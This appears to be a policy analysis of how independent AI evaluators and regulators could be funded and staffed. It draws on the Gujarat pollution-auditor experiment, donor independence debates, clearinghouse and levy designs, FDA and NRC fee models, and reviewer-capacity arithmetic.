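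Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
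- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that factories paid under the old system.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

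Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old system, which showed how often auditors there had misreported. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Misreported readings tended to fall just below the pollution limit. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), examined soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of readings just below the limit, while back-checks found only 19% there. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors became more honest but not entirely reliable.

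Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the change. The factories then cut their pollution, with the dirtiest cutting the most. One measure of organic pollution in their wastewater fell from roughly 300 to 150 milligrams per litre.

The researchers also tried sending government inspectors more often. This raised inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year per factory, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The estimate was uncertain, so there may have been a modest effect. The extra inspections produced more warnings but no significant increase in costly penalties, which is a reason to consider what happens after checks before spending more on them.

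The companion report puts the extra cost of honest audits at about $400 a year per factory for doing the work properly and $180 for back-checks. The old average price was about $480, so the new system is roughly 2.2 times as expensive. The researchers valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per factory, but they called their estimates tentative and could not rule out that society was no better off overall.

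### Would the same reform work for AI?

Gujarat's record is most worrying for laws that rely on accreditation but leave the client to pay. California's SB 813 takes roughly this approach: the state will designate evaluators, but the company being assessed pays them at market rates. Gujarat's auditors were also officially recognized, and they were rotated and could be disqualified, yet nearly a third of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

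The experiment is less useful for choosing among the reforms, because it tested all four changes together and nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but that evidence did not come from random assignment.

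Pollution measurements are also much easier to repeat. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but two honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the state of the science as well as evaluators' independence. A bonus for matching the back-check could therefore reward the evaluator who runs the most conventional tests. Back-checks would still catch an evaluator who invented results, left out a bad result or never opened the developer's files.

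Random assignment requires several qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model for biological risk or deception. A regulator could draw at random from the two or three evaluators qualified for each subject, so that a hacking specialist isn't assigned to assess biological risk.

The kind of auditor also matters. Duflo and colleagues thought their reform was less useful for Gujarat's largest factories, whose auditors were mostly large nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. METR is more like those institutions than like a small firm selling $200 reports. The Gujarat evidence probably applies better to ordinary high-risk AI, such as CV-screening software, where many vendors could shop among many commercial assessors for the cheapest certificate.

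Factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A developer that loses a voluntary certificate faces no comparable penalty. Random assignment would not fix an evaluation that examines too little, either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

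Back-checks look affordable. If a regulator repeated one in five AAL-1 audits in full, at the highest forecast price of $600,000, the average cost per audit would rise by $120,000. With 15 developers, however, the regulator would repeat only three audits a year, and some evaluators might go years without a check. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would cost about the same and give each evaluator a reason to be careful every time.

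### Evaluators that refuse the developer's money

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

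METR's funding rules used to be looser. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Barnes acknowledged that METR had conflicting incentives, such as the free credits it received from developers.

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues (two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor) studied OpenAI's agents with computing credits that OpenAI had paid for, as Stan reported. The investigators could not keep the credits as profit, so this was a weaker temptation than a fee. But a developer can limit how much evidence an evaluator reads by supplying less computing.

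METR could afford to buy its own credits for an investigation like this. They cost roughly $400,000, less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments METR had raised by August 2026. Buying them would not make METR fully independent, though, because only the developer can provide access to internal models and records. An evaluator that expects to need that access again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer pays it nothing.

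Anthropic has given METR unusually deep access without paying for it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators began working inside the company in October 2026, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it removed much of the supporting evidence from METR's October assessment.

Donations may be enough for a handful of evaluators. If METR spent all $71 million on AAL-3 reviews at $5 million each, it could review 14 developers for one year, or three developers for more than four years. But METR also has to pay for research with that money, and it competes with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially as those companies' salaries soared.

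Relying on a few large gifts can also make an organisation vulnerable. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its *Our funding* lists $22.7 million in general support from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, after $8.5 million from the same funder in April 2025. Epoch AI can plan well ahead with that much money, but it would struggle to replace the donor. An evaluator with a legal duty to audit every developer each year would need a more dependable source of funding.

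### Are donor-funded evaluators independent?

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the new evaluation groups, thinks their legal status as charities hides their ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on charities with similar ties to oil.

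The post responded to a letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum had already set several conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, payment should never depend on the findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control. The Forum also asked for funding that would continue if a developer disliked a report. These conditions deal well with pressure from the developer under evaluation, but they do much less to address where a donor's fortune came from.

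After the post appeared, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its more detailed standard. The reply, Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several gaps:

- AEF-1 asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a competitor, but not whether they recently did or are discussing a job. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
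- It requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but does not forbid a competitor from controlling it. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025.
- It lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The first gap appeared in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. One person who worked on it was in talks about a job at Anthropic, yet the AEF-1 checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's disclosures, which suggests that METR was more open than the standard required. But disclosure is a weak remedy when a job offer might be worth more than the evaluator's current salary, and it would have been better to take that person off the assessment.

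The argument about donors is harder to judge. Bak-Coleman shows connections but doesn't show that they led anyone to soften a conclusion, and METR has published conclusions that were unwelcome to its hosts. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears AI may prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman would reply that public trust also depends on appearances. METR accepts this in its own conflict policy, where it asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less.

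A strict rule, such as barring anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, would also exclude many qualified people and might leave too few experts for an AAL-3 review. A more practical rule would cost little. It would bar evaluators from assessing a recent employer, ban employment discussions during an assessment, and require major donors to disclose their AI investments.

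### Pools, insurers and governments

In an industry pool, developers pay into a shared fund and someone else spends it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently run fund, partly because competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran. Evaluators would qualify by showing good security and a record of finding faults in AI systems. These requirements would keep out amateurs but could also exclude competent newcomers who have not yet had a client.

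No single developer could dismiss an evaluator paid from the pool, but a dominant contributor might still have influence. If one company supplied half of a voluntary fund, its threat to leave would put pressure on the fund's managers even if they never discussed individual audits with it.

Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they have no financial reason to prevent losses above what their policies cover. An audit that lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million would save only $5 million on average, so it would not spend more than that on the audit. Insurers are therefore better placed to pay for checks on ordinary AI products, where a policy might cover most of the likely damage.

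Governments can pay for work that benefits the public even when no customer wants it. In 2024, NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing. In June 2026, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI standards centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

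Tax funding makes an evaluator financially independent of the developer but exposes it to political pressure. An administration that wants its country's companies to win an AI race may not welcome an evaluator's recommendation to slow down. Tax funding also charges the public instead of the companies that create the risk, although that objection is weaker for open models whose developers earn nothing from them.

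### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposes combining industry money with public oversight. Developers that opt in would pay a fee to a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, finance their work and assign them to audits, so a developer could no longer choose its own auditor. The funding is also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market.

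Garcia and Siegel Singh would rather have private auditors test models under government oversight than rely on a government agency to do the testing. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and left them more open to partisan influence. Using private auditors would put some distance between politicians and the tests, though an administration could still pressure the clearinghouse.

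The cost would depend on how many developers take part, as a rough budget shows. Assume each developer has one $1 million AAL-2 audit a year, back-checks add 20%, and the clearinghouse employs 20 people at $250,000 each. The staffing and back-checks are assumptions made for this example, not part of the proposal.

| Yearly cost | 15 developers join | 5 developers join |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | $15 million | $5 million |
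| Back-checks | $3 million | $1 million |
| Clearinghouse staff | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$23 million** | **$11 million** |
| **Per developer** | **$1.5 million** | **$2.2 million** |

Even the larger total is about a ninth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation capacity, so money is not the main obstacle. Having the clearinghouse assign evaluators would also help with the conflicts of interest Bak-Coleman describes, because it could exclude any evaluator with ties to the developer or its competitors.

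A voluntary clearinghouse is weak because developers can opt out. Those with something to hide have the most reason to stay away, and every departure raises the fee for those that remain. Because the clearinghouse would depend on its members' fees, it would be tempted to go easy on them, as an evaluator is when a developer hires it directly. Illinois could reduce this problem without waiting for Congress to make the fee compulsory, by accepting only audits assigned by a clearinghouse for its 2028 mandate. Large developers would then break state law if they left the clearinghouse.

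## How could fees and staffing keep the regulator able to cope?

A regulator that reviewed 30 frontier models a year would need about 18 specialists, or 22 if a third of them left every year. Developers could easily pay for that. A levy of 0.1% on companies that together earn $60 billion would raise $60 million, more than six times what the reviewers' time would cost at the hourly rate of the American nuclear regulator. Finding the specialists is harder. New York announced the first full-time employee of its AI office in September 2026, little more than three months before the state's RAISE Act takes effect.

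### What other regulators charge

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges a company to review a new drug and again every year the drug stays on the market. For October 2026 to September 2027, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and an annual fee of $416,857 per product. The annual fees must supply 80% of the revenue, according to a notice in the Federal Register, so the agency can keep paying its reviewers in a year with few applications.

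The FDA charges small companies less. Its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists a fee of $636,732 for the most demanding kind of device application, or $159,183 for a small business. In the year to September 2026, the FDA could also waive that fee on the first application from a small business with sales of $30 million or less. Makers of generic drugs pay an annual fee in three bands. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists $1,927,291 for large firms, $770,916 for medium ones and $192,729 for small ones, a ratio of 10 to 4 to 1. The FDA sets its rates to reach a revenue target, so larger companies presumably make up for the discounts.

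The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills for reviews by the hour, and it raised its rate by $19 to $337 for fiscal 2026. Assuming 150 working hours in a person-month, a six-person-month review would cost the applicant $303,300. Applicants with well-organised files pay less, which seems fair, but applicants also pay more if the regulator works slowly. The commission now caps these bills, so applicants know in advance the most they could owe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

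The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets less than a quarter of its fee income from reviews and other services. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* lists $188.2 million in service fees and about $630.6 million in annual fees for fiscal 2026. The FDA's split for drugs is similar. An AI regulator would have even more reason to rely on annual fees, because it would have only a handful of applicants, several of which might postpone a release in the same year.

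The European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fee depends on each service's average monthly users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but it cannot exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit. Euronews (2025) reported that the fees had raised €58 million.

Capping fees at a share of profit would work badly for AI. PYMNTS reported Meta's complaint that loss-making platforms pay nothing, however many users they have. A frontier developer that spent all its income on computing would also pay nothing. Even profitable developers would pay little. If companies with $60 billion in combined revenue kept a tenth of it as profit, the cap would limit their total fees to $3 million.

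In September 2025, EU judges annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's EU fees but kept them in effect for 12 months, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* (2025). The Commission called the problem purely procedural and said it would put the calculation method into a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

New York could face a similar argument, because its law gives no calculation method. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before operating a frontier model in the state.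 The Department of Financial Services divides all direct and indirect costs of administering the law among these companies "in pro rata shares", a clause that also appears in the codified version, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

The act requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify what they should be proportional to. The department could base them on revenue or the number of models, or split the total equally among the companies. The office that administers the law can adopt regulations, and it would be wise to use them to set the formula before sending the first invoice. Smaller frontier developers pay no share, although they too have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

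The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is negligible for a developer earning $50 billion, so the ban on operating without a statement is the stronger deterrent.

### Sharing a $60 million budget

Suppose an AI regulator costs $60 million a year and supervises three developers, with revenues of $50 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. These figures are invented. The table shows what each developer would pay, with the payment as a share of its revenue in brackets.

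| Method | $50 billion developer | $9 billion developer | $1 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to revenue | $50 million (0.1%) | $9 million (0.1%) | $1 million (0.1%) |
| Equal shares | $20 million (0.04%) | $20 million (0.22%) | $20 million (2%) |
| Bands of 10 to 4 to 1, as for generic drugs | $40 million (0.08%) | $16 million (0.18%) | $4 million (0.4%) |
| In proportion to revenue, with a $30 million cap | $30 million (0.06%) | $27 million (0.3%) | $3 million (0.3%) |
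| In proportion to revenue, with the smallest exempt | $50.8 million (0.1%) | $9.2 million (0.1%) | Nothing |

If the smallest developer kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, an equal share of the levy would take a fifth of that profit. Exempting it from a revenue-based levy would raise the other two developers' bills by less than 2%, so a legislature can exempt small developers at almost no cost to large ones.

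Capping the largest developer's fee at $30 million would triple what the other two pay. A cap still has some justification, because supervising the largest developer probably doesn't take 50 times as much work as supervising the smallest. Without a cap, the regulator would also get 83% of its money from one company. That matters less than it would in a voluntary pool, because the company can't legally stop paying, but it could still move some of its business or lobby for a smaller budget.

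The legislature should fix the budget and let the fee rate vary. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, a 20% fall in the largest developer's revenue would cost the regulator $10 million, perhaps in a year when developers were cutting their own safety teams. New York's approach avoids this, since the companies have to cover the office's costs whatever they earn. But their bills could become less predictable. RAPS reported that one annual fee for makers of over-the-counter drugs rose by almost 150% in a year, from $19,188 to $47,891.

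A levy on revenue would also miss developers that have not started selling anything, even though their models might need as much review as anyone's. The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill two New York legislators introduced in October 2026, would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, partly to catch well-funded start-ups with no public product (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert*, 2026). Charging 0.1% of revenue or of development spending, whichever is larger, would raise an average of at least $333,000 a year from a company that had spent that much.

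The regulator could also combine a levy with a charge for each review. If it copied the FDA's split for drugs, it would raise $48 million from the levy and $12 million from reviews. With 30 reviews a year, each would cost $400,000. The $1 billion developer would pay $800,000 in levy and, if it submitted two models, another $800,000 for reviews. If developers submitted only half the expected models, the regulator would lose $6 million, compared with $30 million if it depended on review fees alone.

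### Subsidies for newcomers

American nuclear regulation already subsidises some newcomers. Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay $154 an hour instead of $337 for certain work. Under the final fee rule in the Federal Register (2026), other companies do not have to cover the overheads left out of the reduced rate, so taxpayers do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put those overheads at $19.6 million in its 2026 budget request.

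An AI regulator could fund a subsidy from the levy instead. Suppose it paid half the cost of ten newcomers' AAL-1 audits each year, at the highest forecast price of $600,000 per audit. The subsidy would cost $3 million a year, of which the $50 billion developer would contribute $2.5 million and the $1 billion developer $50,000. Paying only half would give newcomers a reason to look for a reasonable price.

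Large developers would object to financing their competitors. Their objection would be fair if the money went to companies that could not survive without it, or to a rich company's subsidiary posing as a start-up. New York's law deals with subsidiaries by counting the revenue of affiliated companies towards its $500 million threshold, and a subsidy could use the same test. Tax funding would avoid the objection but could be cut in the next budget.

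Where thresholds already exempt most small developers, a subsidy would mainly help the few companies that have just crossed a threshold. In the EU, it could help many more small vendors of high-risk systems, but most of those markets have no giant AI developers to pay for it.

### How many reviewers?

**Reviewers needed = reviews per year × person-months per review ÷ productive months per reviewer**

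Thirty reviews a year at six person-months each take 180 person-months. A reviewer who loses two months a year to holidays, illness and training has ten productive months, so the regulator needs 18 reviewers. The table shows how that number changes.

| Reviews per year | 1 person-month each | 6 person-months each | 12 person-months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 reviewers | 18 reviewers | 36 reviewers |
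| 60 | 6 reviewers | 36 reviewers | 72 reviewers |
| 120 | 12 reviewers | 72 reviewers | 144 reviewers |

A review that took six person-months would be fairly light. At the invented rate of $10,000 a week used earlier, the forecast fee for an AAL-1 audit pays for about 7 to 14 person-months. A government that wanted to repeat an AAL-2 audit itself should probably plan for the right-hand column or worse.

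The number of reviews depends on how the law defines a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024) put the growth in training compute at more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a sixteenth of the threshold would reach it two years later. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the number of reviews doubled every year, a regulator that started with 18 reviewers would need 72 after two years.

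A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the number of models to review steadier. For example, the law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. The workload would then depend on how many companies keep up with the leader. But as the largest models grew, some smaller models would drop out of review while still dangerous, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

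An AI regulator would also need to revise its budget every year, or at least be able to spend more when applications exceeded a set number. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, but if training compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase about a thousandfold in that time.

A regulator with enough reviewers for its average workload can also have queues when many submissions arrive at once. Eighteen reviewers could form six teams of three, each taking two months per review, and complete 30 reviews over the year. But if nine developers submitted models in the same week, three would wait two months for a team. For the $50 billion developer in the earlier example, a 60-day wait deferred $822 million in revenue. Three extra teams would cost about $4.5 million a year at the nuclear regulator's hourly rate. Developers should therefore want a regulator with some spare staff, even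 if a legislature regards idle reviewers as waste.

The regulator would also lose capacity when reviewers leave. If a third of them left each year and each post stayed empty for six months, it would lose a sixth of its capacity and need 22 posts to do the work of 18 filled ones.

### How many reviewers do governments have?

On 21 September, New York announced that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, would be deputy director of DIGIT, the state's new AI oversight office. He was the office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office has presumably hired others since, and it will need them because large frontier developers must send it a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months. If eight companies did so, one person working ten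 productive months a year would have about a week and a half for each summary, with no time left for incident reports, registrations or the annual report the office must write.

Other parts of the state government are also growing. In November the attorney general created a separate unit to enforce AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The same month, Hochul established a research centre that will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre might eventually train evaluators, but for now it may compete with DIGIT for staff.

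The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 staff in July 2026. If all of them worked only on six-month reviews, they could complete 60 a year. They also have to design tests and deal with models whose developers won't cooperate, so 30 a year would be a good result.

Budgets for the British and American institutes are harder to compare with a reviewer's workload. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both are starting budgets from several years ago, so they are a poor guide to what either body can do today. At the nuclear regulator's rate of about $505,000 per reviewer a year, $10 million would pay for about 20 reviewers for a year and leave nothing for computing.

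Private evaluators now have money on a similar scale. METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for about 140 reviewer-years at that rate. Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on evaluation capacity with Accenture. A government office recruiting experienced evaluators will be competing with both.

Even so, the regulator could probably afford competitive salaries. The highest salary The Future Society found in a 2023 Anthropic job posting was €424,906. Paying 18 reviewers that much would cost €7.6 million a year, compared with €1.8 million at a hypothetical civil-service salary of €100,000. The difference is a little over a tenth of a $60 million budget. Salaries have risen since 2023, and developers also offer shares, but the main obstacle is likely to be public pay scales rather than a lack of money. A legislature could let the regulator set its own pay, as long as the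 levy covered it.

Computing would cost more than salaries in some reviews. If each of 30 reviews used as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation, about $400,000 worth, the total would be $12 million. Reviewers' time would add $9.1 million at the nuclear regulator's rate. That would leave about $39 million of the $60 million budget for security, inspections, enforcement and research into better tests.

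### Reviewing less

The regulator can save the most time by not reviewing every change from the beginning. The FDA does this with medical devices. To change how an approved high-risk device is made, a company can often file a notice for $10,188, or 1.6% of the fee for a new application. A significant design change usually costs $95,510. A change that needs substantial new clinical data, such as a new use for the device, costs $509,386, or about 80% of the fee for a new application.

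Suppose 10 of the 30 AI reviews were of new models and 20 were of modified versions. If a modified version took one person-month to check, the regulator would need 8 reviewers instead of 18. Shorter checks are risky, though, because a small change can matter a great deal, as when a developer weakens a safety filter or gives a model access to new tools.

Someone also has to decide which changes to a model matter. New York requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own safety framework. This is convenient for a small office, but it lets the company with the strongest interest in a high threshold set that threshold. It would be better for the regulator to list some changes that always count, such as a large increase in training compute, and check a sample of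 the rest.

If the regulator certified companies instead of individual models, its workload would not depend on the number of releases. Reviewing 15 companies at 12 person-months each per year would take 18 reviewers, whether the companies released 30 models or 100. Ball argues for certifying companies because developers change their models almost every week and future systems may learn continuously, so "the model" may stop being a fixed thing that anyone can certify. A company review can also cover security, staff practices and models used only internally.

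However, a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Company certificates work best if the regulator keeps the power to test a particular model after a warning sign, such as an unexpectedly high score on a test of hacking ability.

Phased entry gives the regulator time to recruit. If it hired six reviewers a year, it could handle 10 six-month reviews in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. It would make sense to start with the developers of the most capable models. But the Pentagon phased in its cybersecurity certificates and still suspended them when there were too few assessors, so the timetable should depend on how many reviewers have started work. In the meantime, fees can discourage careless applications. The FDA, for example, keeps 25% of the fee when it refuses to accept a drug application for review.

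### Letting private bodies do the reviews

Companies usually apply to the FDA to sell a medical device similar to one already on sale through an application called a 510(k). If an accredited outside reviewer submits the application, the company pays the reviewer and owes the FDA no fee, and the agency has less work to do.

Ball would go much further and have government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Each body could set its own technical standards and decide how to check compliance. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

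The main argument for private bodies is speed, because Ball doubts that a traditional agency could adapt quickly enough. Ball also thinks a central regulator would be undesirable for political reasons. Private bodies could pay market salaries and change their tests without waiting for new legislation. Nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier developer, so allowing several approaches could reveal which ones work. A private body could also pass safety information between developers when sharing it directly might break antitrust law.

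Developers might choose the most lenient certifying body, as Gujarat's factories chose lenient auditors. Ball recognises this risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but competition between the bodies is central to the proposal. The government would need staff who could repeat the tests to judge whether a cheap certificate was also a good one.

The protection from lawsuits is harder to defend. Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost a legal defence, particularly when the makers were large. Protecting certified AI developers from lawsuits could make their products less safe, unless certification prevented more harm than the fear of lawsuits had. Companies that expected to be sued would also have the most reason to opt in, while those that thought a certificate too demanding could stay out. California's SB 813 has private bodies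 and voluntary participation but no such protection, so it may show whether developers want certificates for other reasons.

The RAISE Act 2.0 would require independent private examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, so that the companies cannot run "circles around them". He is surely right, but this means that delegating reviews would not solve the shortage of experts by itself, because private examiners would come from the same small group.

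Delegation would still reduce the number of staff the government needs. If the regulator repeated one in five of 30 reviews, it would need about four reviewers, plus people to license examiners and investigate complaints. Having private evaluators do most of the testing seems a sensible compromise, provided the regulator assigns them, repeats some of their work and does not grant immunity from lawsuits in return.

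### Are the assessors ready?

Illinois has the nearest deadline for audits of frontier developers, with the first due in 2028. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, Bramwell (2026) complained that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is only a slight exaggeration. Several organisations have examined frontier models, but they share no licence, training or settled standard for passing an audit.

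The audits would need few people. If the law covered 15 developers and each audit took 12 person-months, 18 full-time auditors could do the work. Deciding who qualifies is harder. California does not have to publish its criteria for evaluators until 1 January 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin, so Illinois can't count on a list of approved California evaluators for its first round. If New York passes its new bill, its examiners could be in demand at about the same time.

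The federal government has not settled the question either. An accord between the White House and leading developers, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise while undergoing very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is fair.

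Desai also suggests increasing the supply by using mixed teams. Accountants and security assessors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. Together they could do the whole job, which neither group can do alone, and scarce AI experts would work only where they were needed. AICPA, the American accountants' association, and the certification company AIUC recently announced a similar product that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It might suit ordinary business software better than frontier models, because few people can design tests for frontier models.

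Europe has more companies to assess, and the late national arrangements that helped delay its high-risk rules could also leave it short of notified bodies. The rules for biometric systems apply from 2 December 2027. Suppose a member state designates a body with ten assessors in June 2027, and each file takes two person-months. With five productive months before the deadline, the body could finish 25 files. The 26th vendor in the queue would wait until after the deadline, even if it had applied on the first day. If the state designated the same body in January, the body could finish about 50 files.
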